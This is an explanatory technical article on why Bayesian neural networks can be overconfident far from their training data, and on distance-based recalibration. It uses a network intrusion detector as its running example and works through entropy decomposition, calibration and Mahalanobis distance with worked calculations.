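# Recalibrating a Bayesian neural network so that it is uncertain far from its training data

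## How a Bayesian neural network expresses uncertainty

An intrusion detection system monitors the traffic on a computer network for attacks. Many such systems contain a neural network trained on labelled examples of ordinary traffic and known kinds of attack. Talpini, Sartori and Savi (2023), in *Enhancing Trustworthiness in ML-Based Network Intrusion Detection with Uncertainty Quantification*, trained one on traffic from a testbed of Internet-connected devices. Their network classified each flow (roughly, the packets that pass between one pair of addresses) as benign or as one of six kinds of attack. They left out three other kinds, including ransomware, so that they could test the network on attacks that were not in its training data.

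A network like this cannot label a ransomware flow correctly. Its last step is the softmax function, which turns the raw outputs (the logits) into seven probabilities that add up to 1, one for each training class. There is no class for "something else", so the ransomware gets one of the seven labels. The probability of that label can still be high, such as 0.98 for "benign". Talpini and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which neural networks gave similarly high scores to inputs from outside their training classes.

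A Bayesian neural network (BNN) is a neural network that keeps a probability distribution over its weights instead of one value for each. (Here "Bayesian network" also means a BNN, though in statistics it usually means a graph of variables and their dependencies.) One can run the ransomware flow through the network with several settings of the weights and compare the resulting labels. If they differ, that is a sign that the network is uncertain. But a BNN can also be confident about inputs far from its training data, so researchers have proposed distance-based recalibration, which starts from the quantities a trained BNN already produces and raises its uncertainty as an input's distance from the training data grows.

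### Weights as a distribution

An ordinary network with weights $w$ maps an input $x$ to class probabilities $p(y \mid x, w)$. Training searches for one setting of the weights that fits the data well. But even a small network has thousands of weights, and many quite different settings fit the training set about equally well. Keeping only one of them discards information about how much their predictions differ.

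The Bayesian treatment keeps all the possible weight settings and attaches a probability to each. It begins with a prior $p(w)$, a distribution over the weights before any data are observed. The usual choice is a Gaussian centred on zero, which favours small weights. Engineers already train ordinary networks with "weight decay", a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, and Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Laplace Redux* that this penalty is equivalent to a Gaussian prior. To keep their comparison fair, Talpini and colleagues matched the BNN's prior to the ordinary network's decay strength of 0.1, which gave a prior variance of 1/(2 × 0.1) = 5.

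Bayes' theorem then combines the prior with the training data $D$ and gives the posterior:

$$p(w \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w)\, p(w)$$

A setting of the weights that explains the training labels badly ends up with almost no posterior probability. To classify a new input, the BNN averages over the posterior, and the result is the predictive distribution:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, w_s)$$

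In practice, a computer calculates the right-hand side by drawing $S$ settings of the weights from the posterior, running the input through the network once with each, and averaging the class probabilities. An ordinary network is the special case in which the posterior puts all its probability on one setting.

The averaging seems to help even on the seven known classes of traffic, where Talpini and colleagues' BNN labelled 96.6% of test flows correctly, against 91.8% for the ordinary network. Both figures are means over 16 training runs. They credit the averaging, but the ordinary network also had batch normalisation layers (which rescale the signals between layers during training) and the BNN did not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of averaging. In a more informative test, they discarded more and more of the least certain predictions and measured accuracy on the rest. The BNN's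 accuracy rose throughout, while the ordinary network's rose and then fell, which means that some of the labels it was most confident about were wrong.

### Approximating the posterior

Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a network of practical size, so every BNN in use relies on an approximation.

Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions and searches for the member closest to the posterior. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, gave each weight its own Gaussian, with a mean and a standard deviation to learn, which doubles the number of parameters. At each training step the algorithm draws random noise, scales it by the standard deviations and adds it to the means to get one concrete network, and then adjusts both by ordinary backpropagation. The quantity to minimise is

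$$\mathrm{KL}\big[q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(D \mid w)\big]$$

where $q$ is the fitted distribution and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. The first term holds the weights near the prior and the second rewards fit to the data. Talpini and colleagues built their BNN this way.

The Laplace approximation starts with a network trained in the normal way. It places a Gaussian over the weights, centred on the trained values, and takes the covariance from the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The Gaussian is narrow where the loss rises steeply around the trained weights, and wide where the loss is flat and the weights could move a good deal without hurting the fit. The method is post-hoc, meaning that it needs no retraining, and Daxberger and colleagues note that it works even on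 a downloaded, pre-trained network. The Hessian grows with the square of the number of weights, so a million weights would need a trillion entries. Practical versions therefore keep only the diagonal or blocks of the matrix, or treat only the last layer as uncertain. Daxberger and colleagues wrote a library for the PyTorch framework that does this, and *laplax* (2025) introduces one for JAX.

Deep ensembles are a cruder alternative to BNNs. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, trained the same network several times from different random starting weights, five by default, and averaged the predictions. Gillis and Trappenberg's (2026) survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, reports that ensembles have consistently beaten approximate Bayesian methods in benchmarks, although the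 lead narrows once the individual members are calibrated. They attribute the lead to separate training runs reaching separate regions of good weights, whereas a single Gaussian covers only one such region and so understates how much plausible networks can differ. However, an ensemble of five takes five times as much compute to train and five times as much storage as a single network.

### Splitting the uncertainty in two

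A predictive distribution is a list of probabilities, and a detector needs a single number. The standard choice is entropy. For $K$ classes with averaged probabilities $p_c$,

$$H = -\sum_{c=1}^{K} p_c \ln p_c$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when all $K$ classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats, and the maximum is 0.693 nats for two classes and 1.946 nats for seven.

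High entropy can have two quite different causes. A flow may resemble two kinds of known traffic so closely that more training data would not settle the matter. This is aleatoric uncertainty. Or the training data may say so little about flows of this sort that plausible settings of the weights give different answers, which is epistemic uncertainty. A BNN can separate them, because it has the individual predictions as well as their average:

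$$\underbrace{H\Big[\tfrac{1}{S}\textstyle\sum_s p(y \mid x, w_s)\Big]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{S}\textstyle\sum_s H\big[p(y \mid x, w_s)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(y; w \mid x, D)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions. The epistemic part is the rest of the total, and it estimates the mutual information between the label and the weights. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes this as how much uncertainty about the label would fall if one learned the weights. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) notes that the epistemic part is never negative, because a mixture of distributions has at least as much entropy as those distributions have on average.

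Suppose two sampled networks classify an input into two classes, and one outputs (0.9, 0.1) while the other outputs (0.1, 0.9). The average is (0.5, 0.5), and its entropy, the total uncertainty, is 0.693 nats. Each network's output has entropy −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325, so the aleatoric part is 0.325 and the epistemic part is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. If both networks output (0.5, 0.5), the average and the total stay the same, but the epistemic part is zero.

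| Network A | Network B | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 |

Total entropy alone cannot distinguish these cases. The difference matters a lot for spotting new attacks, since total entropy also flags familiar but ambiguous traffic. Talpini and colleagues have some indirect evidence that the split reflects a real difference. They used the BNN to select which flows a human expert should label next. Selecting by epistemic uncertainty matched the score of the full training set with about 11% of the samples, and did so faster than selecting by total entropy or at random.

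In the bottom row of the table, though, the two networks favour different classes, yet the epistemic part is close to zero because each network's prediction is so spread out. Gillis and Trappenberg discuss this as a known weakness of mutual information when there are several classes. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adds that mutual information does not peak under complete ignorance, and cites work in which estimates of it fell to near-random performance once the data contained real noise. The paper instead measures epistemic uncertainty by the variance of each class probability across weights. In the table, variance would give 0.16 for the top row and 0.01 for the bottom row, about the same ratio as mutual information gives, so changing the measure does not fix this case.

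There are two further reasons not to take the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty too literally. First, mutual information assumes that the weights are random, as they are in a BNN. A deep ensemble is a handful of fixed networks, so applying the same formula to it needs a separate justification. Second, Gillis and Trappenberg stress that the boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the model and its inputs. For example, Talpini and colleagues removed timestamps and IP addresses from their data. If two flows differed only in those fields, the network would have to treat the difference as noise, but a network given those fields could learn it.

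### Two meanings of calibration

The word "calibration" covers two aims, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues were careful to test them separately.

In its usual sense, calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Among all the flows that a network labels with probability 0.8, about 80% should turn out to have that label. The common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

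$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{|B_i|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_i) - \mathrm{conf}(B_i)\big|$$

Here $B_i$ is the set of predictions in bin $i$, and $n$ is the number of predictions in all $M$ bins. Say 60% of a network's predictions have a mean confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.90, and the other 40% have a mean confidence of 0.75 and an accuracy of 0.65. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

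The standard fix that needs little computation is temperature scaling. It divides all the logits by one number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax, and chooses the $T$ that best fits held-out data. A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together. Scaling doesn't change the order of the classes, so the accuracy stays the same.

These tests all use familiar data, so a network can pass them and still be confidently wrong about a new attack. Temperature scaling does not help much, because $T$ is the same for every input and is fitted to held-out data from the same source as the training data. If a ransomware flow produces a logit for "benign" that is 10 higher than the logit for the only other class, the probability of "benign" is 0.99995. A temperature of 2 lowers it only to 0.993. Gillis and Trappenberg conclude that such methods correct the scale of a network's confidence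 without making that confidence respond to gaps in the network's data.

The other aim is for uncertainty to be high on unfamiliar data. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution if it does not. Despite its name, distance-based recalibration is meant to raise uncertainty on out-of-distribution inputs. A correction could do this very well without changing the ECE on in-distribution inputs.

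### From a score to an alarm

An uncertainty-based detector compares a score $S(x)$, such as the epistemic uncertainty, with a threshold $\tau$, which an operator would typically set from scores on known traffic. If $S(x) > \tau$, the system flags the input as unknown and can pass it to a person. Otherwise it outputs the usual label.

Two rates describe how well this works. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of out-of-distribution inputs that the system flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of in-distribution inputs that it flags wrongly. If the system flags 20 of 1,000 known flows and 60 of 100 ransomware flows, the FPR is 2% and the TPR is 60%. In ordinary security work, a false positive is harmless traffic mistaken for an attack, but here a known attack flagged as unknown is also a false positive. Talpini and colleagues use the term "false unknowns".

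Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate. Plotting TPR against FPR for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it is the AUROC. This area equals the probability that a randomly chosen out-of-distribution input scores higher than a randomly chosen in-distribution one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for a score that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect score.

The AUROC is convenient because it needs no threshold, but it also counts thresholds at which the FPR is too high for any operator to tolerate. Talpini and colleagues therefore also computed the area for FPRs below 20% only, rescaled so that a perfect detector still gets 1 and a random one gets 0.1. This can change which method ranks higher. On the three held-out attacks, their BNN had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.81 for Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, a method that needs only one ordinary network.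 Below 20% FPR, the BNN scored 0.61 and Deep Deterministic Uncertainty scored 0.65.

The BNN does better on both measures than the plain network from the start of this section, which had an AUROC of 0.75, and only 0.34 in the low range. Using a distribution over weights therefore helps considerably, but an AUROC of 0.84 still means that a held-out attack scores below a familiar flow about one time in six. Talpini and colleagues suggest this is likely because simple BNNs can be overconfident in regions far from any training data.

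## Why a Bayesian neural network can be confident far from its data

The overconfidence that Talpini and colleagues suspected has a mathematical basis, which begins with ordinary networks, where the problem is worse.

### Ordinary networks

Many networks apply the ReLU function, max(0, z), between layers. Its graph is two straight lines joined at zero. A network of linear layers and ReLUs therefore divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, used this to prove that the confidence of such a network approaches 1 as the input moves away from the data in almost every direction.

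Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $t$, so that it moves outwards in a straight line from the origin. The regions are convex, which means that a line that leaves one cannot come back to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, the logit of class $k$ is $t\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$, with $v_k$ and $a_k$ fixed. If $k$ is the class with the steepest slope, its probability is

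$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\neq k}\exp\big(t\,(v_l-v_k)\cdot x + a_l-a_k\big)}$$

Every exponent goes to minus infinity as $t$ grows, so the probability goes to 1. With two classes and a logit of $2t$, the probability is 0.88 at $t = 1$ and 0.99995 at $t = 5$. The proof fails only where two classes have exactly the same slopes, and Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network where this happens.

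Hein and colleagues also multiplied the pixel values of random-noise images until a network was 99.9% confident in some class. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), 8.1 for one trained on small photographs (CIFAR-10) and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers (SVHN). Most of the multiplied images are not valid, because their pixel values exceed the maximum, and the theorem strictly applies only to inputs without a maximum. But when they brought the values back into the valid range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on nearly all of the images. The theorem fits network traffic better than photographs, because a flow's duration or byte count has no maximum unless an engineer sets one.

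Training a network to avoid this problem only moves it farther from the data. Hein and colleagues trained other networks to be unsure about noise images. The median factor rose to 3 × 10¹⁵ for digits but only to 45.3 for CIFAR-10, and it stayed at 9.9 for CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

Unlike a ReLU network, a radial basis function (RBF) network is uncertain far from its training data. Its logits are weighted sums of terms $\exp(-\gamma\|x-x_l\|^2)$, one for each training point $x_l$. Far from all the training points, every term is close to zero, so the logits are too, and the classes get nearly equal probabilities, as one would want from any classifier. This happens because the formula for the logits explicitly includes distance from the training data, which a ReLU network's formula does not.

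### What a distribution over the weights changes

*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) proves that, for two classes, a Gaussian over the weights keeps confidence far from the training data below 1, at a level that depends on the Gaussian's mean and covariance.

With two classes, a single logit $f$ is enough, and the probability of one class is $\mathrm{sigmoid}(f) = 1/(1+e^{-f})$. If the weights have a Gaussian distribution with a modest spread, the logit for a given input is also approximately Gaussian, with some mean $m$ and variance $v$. The predictive probability is the average of $\mathrm{sigmoid}(f)$ over that Gaussian. This average has no exact formula, but the sigmoid is very close to $\Phi(\sqrt{\pi/8}\,f)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian, and the average of $\Phi$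 over a Gaussian does have one. Using it, and then converting $\Phi$ back to a sigmoid, gives

$$p \approx \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right)$$

The variance thus shrinks the logit towards zero, but not necessarily by enough to make the network uncertain. Far out along a line, the logit is roughly $t\,(u \cdot x)$, where the slope vector $u$ depends on the weights. Because $t$ multiplies $u$, the logit's mean and standard deviation both grow in proportion to $t$, and its variance grows in proportion to $t^2$. For large $t$, the 1 under the square root becomes negligible, so the numerator and denominator both grow in proportion to $t$ and their ratio approaches a constant.

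For example, let $m = 2t$ and $v = t^2$. The limit is sigmoid(2/√(π/8)) = sigmoid(3.19), or about 0.96.

| $t$ | Confidence, ordinary network | Confidence, BNN | Total entropy, BNN (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| 10 | above 0.99999 | 0.96 | 0.17 |
| limit | 1 | 0.96 | 0.17 |

The BNN is less confident than the ordinary network in every row, but its confidence still rises with distance. A detector that used total entropy would rank the input at $t = 10$ as more familiar than the one at $t = 1$.

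Epistemic uncertainty does a little better because it rises with distance, from about 0.05 nats at $t = 1$ to a limit of 0.11, but this is still far below the maximum of 0.69. At a very large distance, every sampled network gives one class a probability close to 1, so the only remaining uncertainty comes from the few networks that predict the other class. The logit is negative for 2.3% of the networks, those for which the Gaussian is more than two standard deviations below its mean. The exact limit of the predicted probability is therefore 0.977, and the approximation loses some accuracy when it converts $\Phi$ back to a sigmoid.

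Kristiadi and colleagues also showed that a Gaussian over the last layer's weights is sufficient. If that Gaussian has mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the far-away confidence is at most

$$\mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{\pi/8\;\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right)$$

where $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the variance in the direction in which the posterior is narrowest. If the data determine some combination of the last-layer weights very precisely, the bound is close to 1 and promises very little. In Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, the same researchers acknowledge this weakness and propose to add variance that grows with the cube of the distance, which does bring the limit down to equal probabilities.

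In experiments the limit was often much lower than 0.96. Kristiadi and colleagues trained networks on the two most easily confused classes from each of four image datasets, then tested the networks on noise images multiplied by 100. The ordinary networks had a mean confidence between 98.8% and 100%, and a Laplace approximation on the last layer lowered it to between 50.6% and 67.5%.

These good results depended on a tuning step, though. Confidence falls as the prior variance rises, and the researchers chose the prior variance so that the network would be unsure about a sample of noise images. The test inputs were the same sort of noise, only larger. The wide prior also made the network less sure about real photographs: on the CIFAR-10 pair, mean confidence on ordinary test images fell from 96.3% to 76.4%. (The labels stay the same under the approximation above, because dividing a logit by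 a positive number doesn't change its sign.)

The theorem covers only two classes, and results with more classes were mixed. On noise multiplied by 2,000, last-layer Laplace reduced mean confidence to 17.4% for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. For the ten MNIST digits, confidence stayed at 99.9%. The AUROC was 0.096, which means the BNN nearly always ranked noise as more familiar than real digits. A Laplace approximation over all layers that keeps some of the correlations between weights lowered the confidence for MNIST to 55.6% and raised the AUROC to 0.973.

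### Far from the data, the prior decides

In *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) argue that replacing the Gaussian approximation with the exact posterior would not necessarily prevent such failures.

In their thought experiment, a model class contains only two functions, $g$ and $h$, which differ at every input, and $g$ generated the data. After enough observations, the posterior puts all its probability on $g$, so no epistemic uncertainty remains anywhere, even far from the observations. Bayesian inference has worked perfectly, but it doesn't help detect unfamiliar inputs. Uncertainty rises away from the data only if the posterior contains functions that agree on the data and disagree elsewhere, and whether it does depends on which functions the prior allowed.

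A neural network can represent far more than two functions, so the argument needs another step. As the layers of a BNN become infinitely wide, and with a suitable prior on the weights, it turns into a Gaussian process (GP), a distribution over functions for which exact inference is possible in regression problems. A GP's prior is a kernel $k(x, x')$, the covariance between the function's values at two inputs. After training on points $x_1, \dots, x_n$, its variance at a new input $x_*$ is

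$$k(x_*,x_*) - \sum_{i=1}^{n}\beta_i(x_*)\,k(x_*,x_i)$$

where the coefficients $\beta_i$ depend on the training inputs and on $x_*$. The first term is the variance before seeing any data, and the sum is the reduction due to the data.

With the RBF kernel, $\exp(-\|x-x'\|^2/2l^2)$, the first term (the prior variance) is always 1, and the sum approaches zero far from the data. With $l = 1$, after one noise-free observation, the variance is 0.63 at distance 1 and 0.98 at distance 2. With the kernel $k(x, x') = xx'$, every function is a straight line through the origin, so one noise-free observation away from the origin fixes the slope and makes the variance zero everywhere. Both calculations are exact, so the difference comes entirely from the prior.

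Henning and colleagues found that the kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network does not behave like a measure of distance, and that its first term varies with the input. On a two-dimensional dataset with two clusters, its uncertainty did not follow the outline of the data as the RBF kernel's did. They then trained networks of ordinary width with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that approximates the posterior much more closely than a single Gaussian, and the uncertainty looked similar. So approximation was not the main cause, at least in these small problems.

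In *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, D'Angelo and Henning (2021) gave the same network two different priors on its weights in a one-dimensional regression problem. In one, each weight's variance was a constant, and in the other it was that constant divided by the width of the layer. Both fitted the data well, but their uncertainty away from the data was very different. This is because the output layer adds up one contribution from each hidden unit, so with 100 units the constant-variance prior makes the output's prior variance 100 times what it is with the scaled prior. Test data from the same source as the training data may not show which prior is better, because the two give similar predictions near the training data.

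They also trained a GP on image data, treating pairs of MNIST digits as a regression problem with 1,000 training images. One test digit had much higher uncertainty than an image of clothing. They had picked the most uncertain digit and the least uncertain clothing image, so the comparison proves that such reversals occur but can't be used to estimate how often.

For some architectures, one can choose a prior that implies high uncertainty away from the data. D'Angelo and Henning show that networks with cosine activations in place of ReLUs behave nearly like the RBF kernel in low dimensions. This does not help with a ReLU network that is already trained. Other methods shape the prior over functions directly, but they need a list of inputs at which to impose it, and nobody has such a list for unknown attacks. A later section describes a prior that instead widens with distance.

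A prior that gives high uncertainty everywhere may also reduce accuracy. D'Angelo and Henning generated data from a repeating pattern and fitted it with an RBF kernel and with a periodic one. The periodic kernel had about half the error on held-out data (0.014 against 0.029) because its prior matched the repeating pattern. For the same reason, it remained confident far outside the training range. If the pattern continues there, that confidence is correct. Low uncertainty on distant inputs is therefore a fault only when there is no good reason for it, and raising uncertainty with distance assumes that there is no such reason.

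A BNN can still be a useful detector of unfamiliar inputs without any guarantee, and Henning and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments were limited to low-dimensional problems. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) compared five Bayesian scores with four that use a single setting of the weights, on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with at most 5,000 training images. The Bayesian scores did better than their non-Bayesian counterparts. Small training sets are where one would expect the largest benefit, since they leave the weights most uncertain. Talpini and colleagues' BNN also clearly beat the plain network on traffic data, but Henning and colleagues cite earlier work in which BNNs were often only marginally better. These findings are compatible because a BNN's uncertainty contains some information about unfamiliarity,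 and how much depends on the prior, the architecture and the amount of data.

### Errors from approximate inference

Even with a good prior, an approximate posterior can be less uncertain than the exact one. The variational method that Talpini and colleagues used gives each weight an independent Gaussian, which can make it underestimate uncertainty between clusters of data.

The model $f(x) = w_1 + w_2|x|$ is built from two ReLUs, since $|x| = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$. Both weights have a prior variance of 1. The data are 50 observations at $x = -1$ and 50 at $x = 1$, each with a noise variance of 1. Because $|x| = 1$ at both points, the data determine the sum $w_1 + w_2$ very precisely, but not how it is divided between the two weights. At $x = 0$, in the gap between the clusters, the prediction is $w_1$.

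| | Variance at the clusters | Variance in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.010 | 0.502 |
| Independent Gaussians | 0.020 | 0.010 |

In the exact posterior, the two weights are strongly negatively correlated. Independent Gaussians cannot represent this correlation. If they were wide, most of their samples would have the wrong sum and fit the data badly, so the variational objective makes both of them narrow. The resulting variance in the gap is about 50 times too small, and the model is more certain there than at the clusters. A Laplace approximation that keeps only the diagonal of the Hessian has the same error, but one that uses the full Hessian is exact here.

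It is less clear how much this matters in large networks. In Kristiadi and colleagues' test on scaled noise, the diagonal Laplace approximation had a mean confidence of 84.9% on the digits, compared with 55.6% for the version that keeps some correlations. But on CIFAR-10 the two were about equal, at 60.7% and 61.8%.

Averaging over the posterior can also reduce accuracy when the inputs change but the correct labels do not, which statisticians call covariate shift. Suppose one field in the flow records is zero throughout the training data. The weights attached to that field have no effect on any training prediction, so their posterior is the same as their prior. In an ordinary network, weight decay shrinks these weights to nearly zero. If a new device then sets the field to 1 in otherwise normal traffic, the ordinary network's prediction barely changes. In a BNN with a prior variance of 5,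 as in Talpini and colleagues' network, each sampled network adds a random number with a standard deviation of 2.2 to every hidden unit connected to the field, and the averaged prediction may well be wrong.

In a detector, the sampled networks will tend to disagree, which is useful if the field is a sign of a new attack but produces a false positive if it isn't. The training data contain no information about which is the case, so we can only tell from prior knowledge. D'Angelo and Henning make this point about covariate shift generally, and mention priors that Izmailov and colleagues proposed for such shift.

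### Why one temperature for all inputs cannot repair this

Temperature scaling applies the same temperature $T$ to near and far inputs. In an ordinary two-class network with logit $2t$, it changes the probability to sigmoid($2t/T$). This probability still approaches 1 as $t$ grows, but it reaches any given level of confidence at a value of $t$ that is $T$ times larger.

In a BNN, there are two places to apply the temperature. One can divide each sampled network's logit by $T$ before averaging. In the example above, the mean becomes $2t/T$ and the variance $t^2/T^2$, and the formula gives

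$$\mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{2t}{\sqrt{T^2+\pi t^2/8}}\right)$$

As $t$ grows, $T^2$ becomes negligible, so the limit is again 0.96 for any temperature. Applying $T = 2$ after averaging lowers the limit to 0.83, but it also lowers the confidence at $t = 1$ from 0.84 to 0.70, so the network is still more confident at the far input. With two classes, scaling after averaging never changes a detector's ranking of inputs by total entropy, so the AUROC stays the same.

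The same applies to an ordinary network, and Kristiadi and colleagues' two-class results are mostly consistent with this. Scaled noise had an AUROC of 0.113 on the CIFAR-10 pair and 0.505 on the SVHN pair, both with and without temperature scaling. The AUROC changed on the other two pairs, probably because many confidences had rounded to exactly 1 and produced ties. On a small artificial dataset, temperature scaling lowered the confidence on the training data but left it high far away, which is the opposite of what a detector needs.

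Hein and colleagues conclude more broadly that, for ordinary ReLU networks, no method that uses only the classifier's output can identify these distant inputs. A distant input and a very typical one can both produce a probability of 0.9999. To tell them apart, a correction needs other information about the input, such as its distance from the training data.

### Standard recalibration on external data

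Moulaeifard, Bench and colleagues found in *Uncertainty Reliability Under Domain Shift* (May 2026) that global recalibration can still be worth doing when the data change. They trained networks on recordings from one hospital database to estimate blood pressure from the optical pulse signal that wearable devices record. They fitted the recalibration on separate patients from the same database, then tested on four external datasets without further adjustment.

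Some of their networks used Monte Carlo dropout, which approximates a BNN by repeating each prediction several times with different random parts of the network switched off each time. The spread of the predictions is the epistemic uncertainty. One type of network predicted only blood pressure, so this spread was its only measure of uncertainty. Another type also predicted the variance of the noise in each reading.

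To judge the uncertainty they used the Winkler score, which is the width of the predicted interval plus a penalty if the true value lies outside it. For a 95% interval, the penalty is 40 times the distance by which the interval misses. An interval 50 mmHg wide that misses by 3 mmHg scores 50 + 120 = 170, and lower is better. These are the scores for systolic pressure with 4% dropout, before and after temperature scaling, which in regression multiplies every predicted variance by the same number:

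| Test data | Pressure only: before | after | Pressure and variance: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as training | 466 | 82 | 85 | 79 |
| BCG | 378 | 80 | 90 | 71 |
| Sensors | 652 | 127 | 174 | 130 |
| UCI | 825 | 181 | 285 | 175 |
| PPGBP | 773 | 130 | 181 | 155 |

Temperature scaling helped in every row. The pressure-only networks improved greatly because their intervals were much too narrow everywhere, including on data from the training source, and one multiplier can fix that. The networks that also produced a variance are a more interesting test because their intervals were already reasonable on that data. Their scores fell by 39% on UCI, 25% on Sensors, 22% on BCG and only 14% on PPGBP. These are medians of five training runs that differed a lot, so small differences between datasets may not mean much. Conformal prediction and isotonic regression also helped these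 networks on all four external datasets, by varying amounts.

Even after recalibration, the score on UCI was more than twice the score on familiar data. Part of that gap is unavoidable because the blood pressure estimates were worse on UCI. But the predicted uncertainty also rose less than the errors did. Among networks without dropout that produced a variance, the average error was 51% higher on PPGBP than on familiar data, while the predicted uncertainty was only 15% higher. Multiplying every predicted uncertainty by the same factor would not change that 15%.

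Moulaeifard and colleagues conclude that recalibration helps under distribution shift to the extent that the relationship between predicted uncertainty and actual error carries over from the calibration data. This relationship does not always carry over. For ensembles of pressure-only networks on PPGBP, temperature scaling and conformal prediction could make the scores substantially worse.

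## Measuring distance from the training data

A correction that raises uncertainty with distance needs a measure of how far an input lies from the training data. A distance computed directly on raw inputs, such as the sum of squared differences between two flow records, can hide the few differences that matter, because it also includes many values that vary for reasons unrelated to the classes.

A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). If each value varied independently with a standard deviation of 1, the squared distance between two photographs would average 6,144, with a standard deviation of 157. An unfamiliar photograph that differed by 5 in one informative value would raise the average by 25, far too little to notice. With 64 values instead of 3,072, the average would be 128 and the standard deviation 23, so an increase of 25 would be much easier to detect.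 Pixels in real photographs are not independent, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

Most methods therefore compare feature vectors, the values in a network's last hidden layer. Training shapes these values to separate the classes, so two images of the same digit in slightly different positions tend to have similar feature vectors even though many of their pixels differ. The network also already computes the feature vector to make a prediction. The last hidden layer has 64 values in Talpini and colleagues' networks, but other layers are often much larger. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* that a modern network can have more than a million intermediate values, which harms any method that relies on distances.

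In a BNN the hidden-layer weights may be random too, so each sampled network produces a different feature vector for the same input. One can either fix the weights at their means or average over the samples.

### Distance to the centre of the data

Uncertainty-Corrected BNN (UC-BNN), Talpini and colleagues' own method, adds a term to the predicted entropy that depends on distance. To measure the distance, they treat all the training feature vectors as one Gaussian with mean $\bar z$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The Mahalanobis distance of a feature vector $z$ is

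$$d(z,\bar z)=\sqrt{(z-\bar z)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\bar z)}$$

With a single feature, this distance is the number of standard deviations between $z$ and the mean. With several, the inverse covariance gives less weight to directions in which the training data vary a lot. For example, if two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 10 and 1, a change of 10 is a distance of 1 in the first feature and 10 in the second.

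Familiar inputs lie farther from the mean as the number of features grows. For Gaussian data with 64 features, the squared distance averages 64, so a typical training input is about 8 from the mean. A threshold should therefore be based on the distances of known inputs rather than on a rule of thumb such as "three standard deviations".

Outliers in the training data can distort the mean and covariance. If 99 values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the hundredth value is 100, the overall mean becomes 1 and the standard deviation 10. A new input at 10 then has a distance of 0.9 instead of 10. To avoid this, Talpini and colleagues used the Minimum Covariance Determinant, a robust estimator that estimates the mean and covariance from the most compact subset of the data.

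Robust estimation also has a risk when the data contain several classes. Injection attacks made up only 4% of the known flows. If their feature vectors lie apart from the others, the estimator may treat them as outliers, and a known attack will then appear far from the training data.

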